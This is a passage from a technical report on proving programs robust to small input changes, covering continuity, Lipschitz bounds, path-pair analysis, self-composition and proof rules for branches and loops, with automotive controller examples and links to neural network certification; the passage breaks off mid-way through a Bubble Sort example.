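# Proving programs robust to small input changes: symbolic robustness analysis and its relation to neural network certification

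## What it means to prove a program robust

Robustness analysis is a branch of program verification concerned with how much a program's output can change when its input changes a little. Verification aims at a mathematical proof, usually found by a tool, that covers every input the program could receive, not just the ones somebody has tested. Robustness matters wherever inputs carry error, as sensor readings and scientific measurements do, because a program that is right on the exact value may do something very different on the measured one.

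A program with a single branch might take a real number x and return x + 1 if x is greater than 0, and x otherwise. Input 0 gives 0, and input 0.001 gives 1.001. The two outputs stay more than 1 apart however close the second input gets to 0, as long as it stays positive.

The absolute value program also has a branch, returning x if x is at least 0 and −x otherwise. The inputs −0.001 and 0.001 take different branches, but both give 0.001. Near 0, the two branches compute almost the same number, so switching between them doesn't make the output jump. A branch can cause a jump but doesn't always, and in a program with many branches and loops it is hard to tell by reading the code whether one will.

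### Software and continuity

For a long time, computer scientists assumed that a small change to a program's input would normally make its output jump. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, listed "the absence of continuity" among the reasons why formal verification of real programs would be hard to justify. Parnas (1985) made the best-known version of the argument in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, a set of essays on why he thought nobody could trust the software for the planned American missile shield. Parnas, a software engineer, had resigned from a panel advising on the project's computing.

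Parnas argued that analog systems contain no hidden surprises because they can be described by continuous functions: "Small changes in inputs will always cause correspondingly small changes in outputs." Software has an enormous number of discrete states and little repetition in its structure, and the functions that describe it "are not continuous functions". He did not expect any advance in technology to remove this difference. Mathematical logic can handle discontinuous functions and was the obvious substitute for calculus, but he judged it still far from handling even small software systems.

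This is too strong as a statement about all software, as absolute value shows. In *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) replied to Parnas that many everyday programs, including sorting and shortest-path algorithms, are continuous in the ordinary mathematical sense. They granted that complete software systems rarely are, so the disagreement is partly about whether to consider a whole system or its modules.

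De Millo and Lipton (1991), in *Defining software by continuous, smooth functions*, proved that for any software system described as a discrete state transition function, some smooth function on the reals agrees with it on every legal state. This result doesn't limit how far the output moves when the input changes slightly, because a smooth function can be arbitrarily steep between two neighbouring states. Foo (1993), in *Comments on "Defining software by continuous smooth functions"*, discussed a different kind of discontinuity, in which a small change to the code causes a large change in behaviour. In this report, the code stays fixed and only the input changes.

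Control engineering supplied a more practical reason to ask. A control law is the mathematical rule that turns sensor readings into commands, for a brake or a valve, say, and control theory has well-developed methods for designing laws that tolerate small errors in the readings. But those methods prove properties of the law, not of the program that implements it in the car. *CLSE* (Majumdar, Saha and colleagues, 2012) describes how analysts had divided the work. Some modelled the physical system carefully and reduced the controller to a mathematical function, while others modelled the controller's code and let its sensors read any value in their range. The first approach can miss a jump in the output that the programmer introduced. *Symbolic Robustness Analysis* (Majumdar and Saha, 2009) presents a tool that looks for such jumps. Finite precision is a further source of error, as *Robustness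 analysis of finite precision implementations* (Goubault and Putot, 2013) points out, because any elementary computation may add a small error.

Software testers were also interested in continuity. If a square root routine gives the right answer for 10, 100 and 1,000, a tester is inclined to trust it for the values in between, and *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with the 2012 article, observes that this inference rests on continuity. Hamlet argued in 2002 that continuity was a sensible notion for software, but concluded, as Chaudhuri and colleagues report, that "it is not possible in practice to mechanically test for continuity" once a program has loops. A slightly different input may make a loop run one more time, and continuity concerns arbitrarily small changes, of which a tester can try only a few. A proof, however, does not have to run the program, and the first proof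 rules for continuity appeared in 2010.

### Four ways to say "small change"

Every definition of robustness needs a way to measure change. A metric is a rule d that assigns a distance to any two values. The distance is never negative, is zero only when the values are equal, and is the same in both directions, and going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly. For two numbers, the usual metric is |x − y|. For two arrays of equal length, it is often the L-infinity distance, which is the largest difference between corresponding entries. Changing one entry by 0.1 therefore gives the same distance as changing every entry by 0.1. Chaudhuri and colleagues set the distance between arrays of different lengths to infinity. A perturbation is a change to the input, whose size is measured by a metric.

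Write P(x) for the output of program P on input x. Then P is (δ, ε)-robust if, for all inputs x and y,

d(x, y) ≤ δ implies d(P(x), P(y)) ≤ ε.

This is a promise about perturbations up to one chosen size. Continuity is a promise about arbitrarily small ones: P is continuous at x if for every ε > 0, however tiny, there is some δ > 0 such that every input within δ of x gives an output within ε of P(x). The program is continuous if this holds at every x. Finally, P is K-Lipschitz if, for all x and y,

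d(P(x), P(y)) ≤ K · d(x, y),

so that the output changes by at most K times the change in the input. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues (2011), in *Proving Programs Robust*, use the name K-robust for this property.

A K-Lipschitz program is continuous, and it is (δ, Kδ)-robust for every δ. But a continuous program may not be K-Lipschitz for any K. Squaring a number is continuous, but raising the input from 1,000 to 1,000.1 raises the output by 200.01, about 2,000 times as much. This factor grows without limit as the input gets larger, so no K works for all real numbers. The same is true of the exponential function. Squaring is 20-Lipschitz if the inputs stay between −10 and 10, however, which is why the 2011 definition allows the claim to be limited to a stated region of inputs.

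Continuity and (δ, ε)-robustness are also separate properties. The jump program from the beginning is discontinuous at 0, but it is (0.1, 1.1)-robust because inputs that differ by at most 0.1 produce outputs that differ by at most 1.1. Whether this guarantee is useful depends on whether an error of 1.1 matters. Squaring is continuous, but it is not (0.1, ε)-robust on all reals for any ε. Parnas's phrase "correspondingly small changes" therefore describes a stronger property than continuity. Read literally, it means something close to the Lipschitz property, which many continuous functions in engineering lack over their full range.

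A program usually has several variables, so a robustness claim must specify one input variable and one output variable. K may depend on the size of the input, but not on its values. Sorting is 1-Lipschitz for arrays of any length. For example, the array [3.0, 3.1, 7.0] is already sorted. Perturbing its entries by at most 0.2 can give [3.2, 2.9, 7.0], which sorts to [2.9, 3.2, 7.0]. No position in the sorted array has changed by more than 0.1, although two items have swapped places. A program that computes shortest distances in a network of roads with N edges is N-Lipschitz in the edge lengths, since a route uses at most N edges and each contributes at most the perturbation. If the program also returns the route itself, that second output is not K-Lipschitz for any K, because a tiny change in the length of one road can make a different route the shortest, and the 2011 paper treats two different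 routes as infinitely far apart. It therefore makes little sense to call a program robust without specifying the output and how changes in it are measured.

Most work on neural network robustness concerns local robustness, which is a claim only about inputs near a fixed input x₀. For a network that classifies images, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) define it in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* as the requirement that every input within δ of x₀ gets the same label as x₀. They also give a numerical form, in which the score for each label changes by less than ε. A proof at x₀ does not cover inputs outside that neighbourhood, so proofs at a hundred test images leave nearly all of the input space uncovered.

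### Two runs instead of one

Most program verification concerns one run at a time. For example, "the program never divides by zero" is a claim about each run on its own, and a single bad run refutes it. Robustness is a relation between two runs. When the jump program returns 1.001 on input 0.001, nothing looks wrong until that run is compared with the run on input 0. A program can even give the correct output on every input and still change its output sharply when noise slightly alters the input.

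Claims that relate several runs are called hyperproperties, and those that relate two runs in this way are called 2-safety properties. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) counts robustness over a whole input space as a 2-safety property, and gives a bound on the Lipschitz constant as another example of a hyperproperty. It also uses self-composition, the standard way to make such claims checkable with ordinary tools. One joins the program to a copy of itself with renamed variables, assumes that the two inputs differ by at most δ, and tries to prove that the two outputs differ by at most ε. The joined program has only one run to reason about, but it has twice the variables, and if the original had 10 paths through its code, the joined one has up to 100.

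Local robustness avoids most of this. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, explain why: x₀ is fixed, so its label is known in advance, and running the network once on a nearby input is enough to see whether that input is a counterexample. Without a fixed reference point only a pair of inputs can be one. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, draw the line in the same place, between one varying input and two. (They write ε for the input change and δ for the output change, the reverse of the usage here.)

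If the label version is extended to all inputs, so that any two inputs within δ of each other must have the same label, the network has to give every image the same label. Any image can be turned into any other in steps of at most δ, and the label cannot change at any step. Boetius and Leue raise this objection to what they call the naïve definition. The numerical definition that Katz and colleagues use for whole regions avoids the problem because scores can change gradually between inputs with different labels. Athavale and colleagues keep the labels but require agreement only where the network is confident of at least one of the two answers, so the label can change between nearby inputs if confidence is low for both.

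### The tools of proof

A control-flow path is the sequence of statements a program executes on one input, as determined by the outcomes of its branches. An absolute-value program has two paths. A program with n branches in a row can have 2ⁿ, and a loop may add a path for each possible number of iterations.

Symbolic execution explores a program's paths by running it on symbols instead of numbers. In the version Majumdar and colleagues describe, the tool tracks a formula for each variable's current value and a path constraint, which is the set of conditions the input must meet for execution to follow the current path. For the absolute value function with input α, it finds one path with the constraint α ≥ 0 and output α, and another with the constraint α < 0 and output −α, which together give all the information about the program that a robustness proof needs.

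Formulas of this kind then go to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula true. The usual method is to search for a violation. To test whether the jump program is (0.1, 1)-robust, the solver searches for an x ≤ 0 and a y > 0 with y − x ≤ 0.1 and (y + 1) − x > 1. It can return x = 0, y = 0.05, a counterexample that anybody can check by running the program twice. If the final 1 is replaced by 1.1, no such values exist, and the solver's result of "unsatisfiable" proves that the program is (0.1, 1.1)-robust for pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the branch.

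Abstract interpretation, introduced by Cousot and Cousot in 1977, gives up exactness for speed. It runs the program on simple descriptions of sets of values, such as intervals. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x + 1 lies between 1 and 2, so one step of interval arithmetic covers infinitely many inputs. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) formally states the rule that each step must obey. If the description before the step contains a value, the description after it must contain the result of applying the real operation to that value. The new description may also contain values that the real operation can't produce. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the true answer is always 0, because an interval doesn't record that both terms are the same x.

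A robustness analysis is sound if it never declares a non-robust program robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true claim of the kind it handles and refutes every false one. Abstract interpretation is sound but in general incomplete, so a successful analysis proves robustness, but after a failed one "we do not know whether a correctness property holds or not" (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021). Some tools also return a suspected counterexample, which may be a false alarm. Fukuda and colleagues check theirs by running the actual network on the two inputs.

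Better engineering cannot make an analysis complete for programs in general. The 2012 analysis by Chaudhuri and colleagues handles a language that can express any computation, and they accept that it will fail on some continuous programs. Neural networks of the common kind are more limited, and complete methods exist for them.

### A neural network as a program with branches

A neural network computes in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which a programmer would write as a branch that returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit is on when x is positive and off otherwise. The list of which units are on for a given input is its activation pattern, which corresponds to the control-flow path in a program. There are no loops, so a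 network with n such units has at most 2ⁿ patterns, and within any one of them the whole network is a linear function. Katz and colleagues describe how a solver can in principle settle a claim by checking the patterns one by one. This makes completeness possible, though the work can double with every unit.

The two branches of ReLU agree at 0, as those of absolute value do, so the scores that a ReLU network computes are continuous. Since they consist of finitely many linear pieces, they are also K-Lipschitz for some K. It remains to prove a bound on how much the scores can change. A jump can occur only at the last step, when a classifier picks the label with the largest score.

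A network small enough to work through by hand will serve as the common example in later sections. It has two inputs and two ReLU units:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

As a program it reads:

```
a := x1 - x2;  if a <= 0 then a := 0
b := x1 + x2;  if b <= 0 then b := 0
return a - b
```

Two branches give at most four activation patterns. At the reference input (1, 0), both units are on and the output is 1 − 1 = 0. Each coordinate may move by at most 1, so x₁ ranges from 0 to 2 and x₂ from −1 to 1. The claim to prove is that f(x₁, x₂) ≤ 2.4 for every input in that square. This means that no perturbation of (1, 0) of size at most 1 in the L-infinity distance raises the output by more than 2.4, which is one half of a local robustness claim.

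## Comparing pairs of program paths in control software

In 2009, Majumdar and Saha built a tool that takes a control program, one of its inputs and a perturbation size δ, and computes the largest change in the output that perturbing that input by at most δ can cause. If this change is at most ε, the program is (δ, ε)-robust in that input. The tool compares the program's paths two at a time because nearby inputs may follow different paths, and analyzing each path on its own would not compare their outputs.

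All the other inputs keep their values, but bounds for single inputs can be added to cover changes to several. Suppose that changing the speed reading by δ moves the output by at most ε₁, and changing the throttle angle by δ moves it by at most ε₂. Then changing both moves it by at most ε₁ + ε₂, since one can change the speed first and then the angle. The sum can overestimate the change, though. If a program returns the larger of two numbers and each number changes by at most 0.1, the output also changes by at most 0.1, but adding the two separate bounds gives 0.2.

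### From paths to a single number

The analysis starts by listing the program's paths. Majumdar and Saha built the analysis on Splat, an existing tool for generating tests. Majumdar and colleagues used Splat again for CLSE in 2012 and described how this kind of tool covers every path. The tool runs the program on an actual input while also executing it symbolically. After each run, it picks a branch whose other side it has not yet explored from that point, then starts a new run that follows the same path to the branch and takes the other side. When no unexplored side remains, the tool has a path constraint and an output formula for every path.

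Listing the paths finishes only if there are finitely many. CLSE unrolls loops that run a fixed number of times, which are common in control code. If the number of iterations depends on the input, the listing may never end.

The next step, as Goubault and Putot summarise the algorithm, is to go through the pairs. Take a path i with constraint Cᵢ and output formula fᵢ, and a path j with constraint Cⱼ and output formula fⱼ. The tool looks for two values x and x′ of the perturbed input that

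maximise |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x′)|

subject to Cᵢ(x), Cⱼ(x′) and |x − x′| ≤ δ.

If no values meet a pair's conditions, the analysis discards that pair. It must include pairs with i = j, because two inputs on the same path can give very different outputs if the formula is steep. The result is the largest output difference over all pairs, and an engineer can run the real controller on the two inputs that produce it to see the outputs diverge.

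When the constraints and formulas are linear, each pair of paths gives a linear program, an optimisation problem that solvers can solve exactly. Majumdar and Saha use non-linear optimisation because control code may also multiply inputs together. A non-linear optimiser may stop at a local maximum, which is higher than nearby values but below the true maximum. The inputs it returns are still a valid test case, but the output difference it reports is too small to prove robustness. The analysis is sound only if the optimiser returns the true maximum or a value above it.

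### A program with two paths and four pairs

In 2014, Chen, Jiang and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of Floating-Point Programs by Self-Composition*, took over the 2009 definition and illustrated it with a very short program:

```
if x < 1.001 then y := x + 1001
else y := 1001 * x
```

At x = 1.001, both formulas give 1,002.001, so the program is continuous. The arithmetic here is exact; Chen and colleagues later add the effect of rounding. With δ = 0.1, the four pairs give the following results.

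| Path of x | Path of x′ | Change in output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 1.001 | x′ < 1.001 | the change in input | 0.1 |
| x ≥ 1.001 | x′ ≥ 1.001 | 1,001 times the change in input | 100.1 |
| x < 1.001 | x′ ≥ 1.001 | 1001x′ − x − 1001 | just under 100.1 |
| x ≥ 1.001 | x′ < 1.001 | 1001x − x′ − 1001 | just under 100.1 |

For the mixed pairs, let x = 1.001 − s and x′ = 1.001 + t, where s > 0, t ≥ 0 and s + t ≤ 0.1. The outputs then differ by 1001t + s. This difference approaches 100.1 as t approaches 0.1 and s approaches 0, but never reaches it because s must be positive. A linear programming solver that treats "less than" as "at most" would return 100.1 here too, which is harmless because 100.1 is still an upper bound on the difference.

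The overall maximum is therefore 100.1, which occurs at inputs 2 and 2.1, with outputs 2,002 and 2,102.1. As Chen and colleagues state, the program is (0.1, ε)-robust exactly when ε is at least 100.1.

The large number comes from the steep formula on the second path, not from the branch. In the jump program of the previous section, which adds 1 to positive inputs only, the branch is the cause. With δ = 0.1, the two same-path pairs each give 0.1, and the mixed pairs give 1.1. Knowing which pair produced the maximum gives an engineer a good idea of whether to look at a formula or at a branch.

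The reverse problem is to find the δ that keeps the output change within a given ε. Chen and colleagues define this δ as the largest distance between two inputs whose outputs differ by at most ε. For ε = 100.1 they give the answer 0.1, but their formula yields 100.1. The first path has a slope of 1, so the inputs 0 and −100.1 have the outputs 1,001 and 900.9, which are exactly 100.1 apart. To get 0.1, one has to find how close together two inputs can be when their outputs differ by more than ε. Any perturbation smaller than that distance keeps the output change within ε.

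### One program in place of two runs

Chen and colleagues reach the same maximum by self-composition. If P is the program and P′ its renamed copy, with outputs y and y′, the robustness claim about the input x takes this form:

- **Precondition:** |x − x′| ≤ δ, and every other input equals its copy.
- **Program:** P; P′
- **Postcondition:** |y − y′| ≤ ε.

If every run that starts in a state satisfying the precondition ends in one satisfying the postcondition, then P is (δ, ε)-robust in x. The converse also holds, at least for programs that always terminate.

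Symbolic execution of P; P′, the program joined to its copy, produces the same optimisation problems as comparing pairs of paths. Each path through P; P′ consists of some path i through P followed by some path j through P′. Its path constraint is Cᵢ(x) together with Cⱼ(x′), and at the end y equals fᵢ(x) and y′ equals fⱼ(x′), so there is one optimisation problem for each pair. Joining the program to its copy does not make the problem smaller, but it lets existing verifiers work on it.

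One such verifier is a software model checker, which searches the states a program can reach for one that violates the postcondition. When the claim is false, it returns the full execution that led to the violation, which shows where the two copies diverged. However, it only determines whether the claim holds for a particular ε, so Chen and colleagues had to try one candidate after another to find the maximum.

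Self-composition came from computer security, where researchers used it to prove that a program does not leak secrets. There the precondition is that the two runs have the same public inputs, though their secret inputs may differ, and the postcondition is that they have the same public outputs. For robustness, the perturbed input and the output only need to be close instead of the same.

Chen and colleagues also borrowed a simplification from that field. In security, a branch that depends only on public data goes the same way in both runs, so it does not need to be duplicated. In robustness analysis, the perturbed input takes the place of the secret, and the same applies to any branch or loop that does not depend on it. One of their examples adds 0.1 to x ten times in a loop and returns the smaller of the result and a second input, y. The loop counter does not depend on x, so the joined program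 needs only one loop, which updates x and x′ together, and duplicates only the final comparison. This also makes the proof easier, because the difference between x and x′ plainly stays the same at each step of the single loop. With two loops in a row, a verifier would first have to determine what each loop computes and then compare the results.

### A transmission controller in three analyses

The 2009 evaluation used two pieces of automotive control code. One of them, a simplified controller for an automatic transmission, turned up again in two later papers on other methods, which makes it possible to compare their verdicts on nearly the same program. The controller reads the throttle angle and the car's speed, chooses third or fourth gear, and sets two pressures in the transmission:

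```
limit := 29    if angle < 27
         41    if 27 <= angle < 35
         63    if 35 <= angle < 50
         109   if 50 <= angle < 65
         127   if angle >= 65
if 3*speed <= limit then gear := 3 else gear := 4
pressure1 := 1000
if gear > 3 then pressure2 := 1000 else pressure2 := 0
```

The last line differs from the listing that Chaudhuri and colleagues printed in 2011, where the test is "gear ≥ 3". That is almost certainly a misprint. The gear is always 3 or 4, so the printed test would always succeed and pressure2 would be 1,000 for every input, yet they describe pressure2 as discontinuous. Goubault and Putot, who took the program from the 2009 paper, report that pressure2 is 1,000 at angle 34 and speed 14, but 0 if the angle is 35 or the speed is 13. At angle 34 and speed 14, three times the speed is 42, which is above the limit of 41, so the car is in fourth gear. Speed 13 gives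 39, which is below 41, and angle 35 raises the limit to 63, so either change puts the car in third. The pressure is therefore on in fourth gear and off in third, which matches the test "gear > 3". The test that Goubault and Putot quote as the cause of the jump also compares a value with 3 using "at most".

With this correction, the three analyses agree. Majumdar and Saha found that pressure1 is robust, but that a small deviation in speed can cause a large one in pressure2. At an angle of 34, the switch happens at a speed of 41/3, or about 13.67. Speeds on either side of it give values of pressure2 that are 1,000 apart, however close the speeds are, so the maximum change in pressure2 is 1,000 for every positive δ.

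Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that pressure1 is 1-Lipschitz, which is easy because pressure1 is constant. Their tool correctly failed to prove the same of pressure2, which jumps and so is not K-Lipschitz for any K. The controller needed 60 solver proofs, more than its size suggests, while none of the nine sorting, graph and knapsack algorithms in the same evaluation needed more than three.

Goubault and Putot used FLUCTUAT, an analyser that works by abstract interpretation. They let the angle range from 0 to 90 and the speed from 0 to 40, and allowed an error of up to 1 in both readings at once. FLUCTUAT calculated that pressure1 was 1,000 with no error, and that the error in pressure2 lay between −1,000 and 1,000. It traced most of that error to the test on the gear, and reported that the choice of gear was discontinuous because of the comparison with the limit.

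This does not mean that the controller is wrong, because a gearbox has nothing between third and fourth gear, so some command has to jump. But if the car holds a speed near 13.67 at that throttle angle, sensor noise alone can switch pressure2 on and off from one reading to the next. The severity of this problem depends on how the car responds, which the code does not model.

### Adding the physical system

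Closed-loop symbolic execution (CLSE) analyses a controller together with the physical system it controls, called the plant. The plant must be described by linear differential equations, in which the rate of change of each quantity is a weighted sum of the plant's current state and the controller's commands. At fixed intervals, the controller reads the state and computes a command, which stays constant until the next reading. The user supplies a set of possible starting states and a number of steps.

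The tool follows whole sets of states. At each step, it uses a solver to find every controller path that some state in the current set can trigger. For each path, it works out the commands the controller can issue and the set of states the plant can be in one interval later. It then repeats this from the new set. Describing these sets exactly may take too much computation, so CLSE can use approximations.

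To analyze robustness, Majumdar and colleagues run two of these executions side by side from the same starting state. The reference execution has perfect sensors, while in the other each reading may be off by up to a stated amount. A wrong reading can send the controller down a path that the true state would not have triggered, but the plant still evolves from its true state. CLSE therefore widens each path's constraint by the sensor error and keeps the true states inside the widened region, since the controller might take that path by mistake from any of them.

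A constraint solver takes every pair of paths, one from each execution, and bounds how far apart the two plants can be at the end of the interval, given their distance at the start. This bound becomes the starting bound for the next interval, so deviations can grow or shrink over time.

Majumdar and colleagues tested this on a switching controller, which applies one of two gains depending on the state of the plant. (The gain determines how strongly the controller reacts to a reading.) It has about 50 lines of C and two paths, and the plant has two state variables, x₁ and x₂. With a sensor error of up to 0.01 in each, they obtained these deviations:

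| Starting range of each variable | Steps | Deviation in x₁ | Deviation in x₂ | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 50 | 0.041 | 0.059 | 20 |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | 50 | 0.053 | 0.064 | 40 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 50 | 0.071 | 0.084 | 65 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 75 | 0.068 | 0.081 | 60 |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | 75 | 0.076 | 0.093 | 74 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 75 | 0.134 | 0.151 | 91 |

The deviation is four to six times the sensor error in the first row and 13 to 15 times in the last. It is larger after 75 steps than after 50 for every starting range, so it is unclear from these figures whether it eventually levels off. A guarantee for 75 steps doesn't cover any later step. The printed algorithm also updates its maximum only at the final step, so it would miss a larger deviation earlier in the run that had shrunk by the end.

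The growth of the gap with the starting range is more surprising. If the plant is linear and the controller always applies the same gain, the gap between the two executions depends only on the sensor errors, because the starting state adds the same amount to both executions. The growth must therefore come from switching between gains or from slack in the approximated sets, and the table doesn't separate the two.

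Their second example was a cruise control system with about 200 lines of code, 24 paths and six on/off inputs, which give 64 configurations. They report its running times for ordinary closed-loop simulation, without the second, noisy execution. The paper gives robustness figures only for the two-path controller.

### How the number of pairs grows

Each of the two runs may follow any of the program's n paths, so there are n × n pairs of paths. A program with 24 paths has 576 pairs. Ten branches in a row can give more than a million pairs, and each additional branch can quadruple the number.

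Many of these pairs don't need to be checked. The pair (i, j) is the same problem as (j, i) with the two runs swapped, so n paths give only n(n + 1)/2 distinct pairs, or 300 for 24 paths. Chen and colleagues left the use of this symmetry to future work. Other pairs are impossible because of how the inputs can change. For example, the transmission controller has five limits and two gears, which give ten paths and 100 pairs. If only the speed changes, both runs have the same angle and hence the same limit, so 20 pairs remain. If only the angle changes, by at most 1, one run can't have an angle below 27 while the other has one above 35. These reductions help in practice, but in the worst case the number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of paths.

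The number of pairs grows much faster in a closed loop, because the controller chooses a path at every step. A two-path controller has 2⁵⁰ possible path sequences over 50 steps, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ pairs to compare. Majumdar and colleagues could analyse their controller because almost none of those sequences can occur. The system settles quickly, and from then on the plant's state allows only one path. In ordinary simulation, the number of sequences they had to follow did not increase with the number of steps. A controller that keeps switching paths would be harder to analyse.

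Goubault and Putot note that comparing pairs of paths can produce the inputs that cause the worst deviation, which their own analysis does not, but "at the expense of a much bigger combinatorial complexity". FLUCTUAT merges the results of the two sides after each branch and carries a single description forward. After building CLSE, Majumdar and colleagues also found symbolic execution precise but prone to an explosion in the number of paths, and they proposed combining it with the path merging of abstract interpretation.

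### What a fixed δ leaves unproved

Chaudhuri and colleagues objected instead that the 2009 method fixes the size of the input change in advance. Their own definition, K-robustness, covers changes of every size.

For a given δ, the analysis can return the same maximum output change for a continuous program and a discontinuous one. With δ = 0.001, the program that multiplies by 1,001 above the branch point has a maximum of 1.001. The jump program has the same maximum, because the inputs 0 and 0.001 give 0 and 1.001. With δ = 0.0001, the maxima are 0.1001 and 1.0001. In general they are 1,001δ and 1 + δ, and only the first goes to zero as δ does. The breakdown by pairs hints at the difference, since only the mixed pairs come near the maximum in the jump program. But results for particular values of δ, however many, do not prove that the output change keeps shrinking, which is the difficulty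 Hamlet saw for testers.

A robustness guarantee for small perturbations also bounds the effect of larger ones. If a program is (0.1, ε)-robust on all real inputs, an input change of 1 can be split into ten steps of 0.1, so the output changes by at most 10ε. For the multiplication program, this bound is 1,001, which is the true maximum, but the bound may be very loose for other programs. For the jump program, it is 11, although an input change of 1 never changes the output by more than 2.

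A fixed δ may suit an engineer whose sensor has a known accuracy. Suppose a controller rounds its reading to the nearest 0.01 and sends the result as its command. Its output jumps at every halfway point, so the program is discontinuous and not K-Lipschitz for any K. But it is (δ, δ + 0.01)-robust for every δ, and few machines would respond noticeably to an extra 0.01. The 2009 method can certify this controller despite the discontinuity.

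## Proving that a program is continuous

To prove continuity by comparing paths, an engineer would have to repeat the analysis for infinitely many values of δ. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2010), in *Continuity Analysis of Programs*, avoided this with a method that never chooses a δ. Their analysis works through the program's text, proves that small pieces of code are continuous, and combines those proofs into proofs about larger pieces, much as a calculus student shows that x² + 3x is continuous because sums and products of continuous functions are. According to *Technical Perspective*, automatic reasoning about the continuity of programs with loops had not been possible before.

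### Rules that follow the program text

Each step of a proof establishes a claim of the form

c ⊢ Cont(P, In, Out).

This means that whenever condition c holds before P runs, P is continuous from each input variable in the set In to each output variable in the set Out. Chaudhuri and colleagues give one rule for each way of building a program:

| Piece of program | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
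| An assignment, or no action | Nothing |
| P₁; P₂ | P₁ is continuous, and P₂ is continuous in every state P₁ can end in |
| if b then P₁ else P₂ | Both branches are continuous, and they give equal results wherever a tiny change can flip b |
| while b do R | R is continuous, and the loop meets two further conditions, on when it stops and on which variables matter |

Assignments need no proof because the only arithmetic in the language is addition and multiplication, which are continuous. Halving a number is multiplication by 0.5, but division by a variable would need a check that the variable isn't near zero. A program is also automatically continuous in any integer input, because different integers are at least 1 apart, so a change of less than 1 must be zero.

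The rule for sequences relies on ordinary program verification. For example, the jump program from earlier, which adds 1 to x if x is positive, is discontinuous at 0. If the assignment x := x·x + 1 runs first, x is always at least 1 when the jump program starts. A standard verifier can prove this, and the jump program is continuous at every state with x ≥ 1, so the combined program, which computes x² + 2, is continuous.

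### Branches

For an if-statement, the analysis first builds a formula for the boundary of the test, meaning the states in which an arbitrarily small change can flip the outcome. For example, the boundary of x > 2 is x = 2. The analysis then tries to prove that both branches give the same result at every state on the boundary.

Chaudhuri and colleagues illustrate this with the program

```
if x > 2 then x := x/2 else x := -5x + 11
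```

At x = 2, the first branch gives 2/2 = 1 and the other gives −10 + 11 = 1, so the program is continuous. The two sides have very different slopes, but both results approach 1 as the input approaches 2. For example, 2.01 gives 1.005 and 1.99 gives 1.05. For the jump program, one branch gives 1 and the other gives 0 at the boundary x = 0, so the rule does not apply.

Checking a single point is enough, even though continuity is a claim about all the inputs near it. Suppose that both branches are continuous. If an input lies off the boundary, a small enough change doesn't flip the test, so only one branch matters. If the input lies on the boundary, a tiny change may send the program down the other branch. But that branch is continuous too, so its result on the changed input is close to its result on the original input, which equals the first branch's result there. Chaudhuri and colleagues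 made such arguments once, in a soundness theorem covering all their rules, so the proof for a particular program doesn't have to repeat them.

The proof obligations therefore contain no infinitesimals. The definition of continuity alternates between "for every" and "there is", which SMT solvers handle poorly. The branch rule gives them a much easier problem, which is to check whether any x satisfies both x = 2 and x/2 ≠ −5x + 11. No such x exists, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which completes the proof. Chaudhuri and colleagues used the solver Z3 for these checks.

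The boundary formula may include states where the test can't flip. This is safe, because it only gives the solver more states to check, but it can make a proof fail. For example, the program "if x·x ≥ 0 then x else x + 1" always returns x. Replacing ≥ with = in the test gives the boundary x = 0, where the branches return 0 and 1, so the rule rejects the program even though it is continuous.

Compared with the 2009 method, the rules need far fewer checks, because ten branches in a row have only ten boundaries, however many pairs of paths they create. The price is that each branch must be continuous on its own, even if later code would undo the jump:

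```
if x > 0 then y := x + 1 else y := x
if x > 0 then y := y - 1
```

At the end, y always equals x. Comparing pairs of paths gives a maximum output change of exactly δ for every δ. The branch rule fails on both lines because, at x = 0, the first line's branches give 1 and 0, and the second line either subtracts 1 or doesn't. A programmer could make the proof succeed by merging the two tests into one, so whether it succeeds depends on how the code is written as well as on what it computes.

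### Loops

If the body of a loop is continuous, a tiny change before the first iteration causes a tiny change after it, which causes a tiny change after the second, and so on. The loop rule turns this into a proof by induction. It uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop, and requires the body to be continuous whenever the invariant holds.

The induction fails if the changed input makes the loop run for one more or one fewer iteration. The program "while x > 0 do x := x − 1" has a continuous body, but the input 2 gives 0 after two iterations, while 2.001 gives −0.999 after three. To exclude such cases, the rule requires synchronised termination, which means that wherever a tiny change can flip the loop test, running the body once more must leave the relevant variables unchanged. In this program the test flips at x = 0, where the body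 changes x to −1, so the condition fails.

A small change to the body repairs the program:

```
while x > 0 do
    if x > 1 then x := x - 1 else x := 0
```

The inner test has its boundary at x = 1, where both branches give 0, so the body is continuous. At x = 0, the body leaves x at 0, so the loop satisfies synchronised termination. The loop still runs one more iteration for the input 2.001 than for 2, but the extra iteration only moves x from 0.001 to 0.

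Many numerical programs break this condition harmlessly. Newton's method for the square root of a number a starts from a guess, say 1, and repeatedly replaces the guess x with the average of x and a/x. Suppose it stops once x² is within 0.01 of a. It then needs two rounds for a just below 2.1165 and three for a just above, so the result drops by about 0.0034 at that point. The program is discontinuous, so a sound analysis has to reject it, although few users would care about a jump smaller than the error they already accept.

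The proof tracks a set X of variables and shows that each of them changes only slightly. The other condition on loops is that X must be separable, which means that the final values of the variables in X do not depend on the starting values of any variable outside it. Otherwise, a jump in an untracked variable could cause a jump in a variable in X.

Both conditions come up in Bubble Sort, which repeatedly goes through an array and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order:

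```
for j := 1 to |A| - 1
    for i := 1 to |A| - 1
        if A[i] > A[i+1] then
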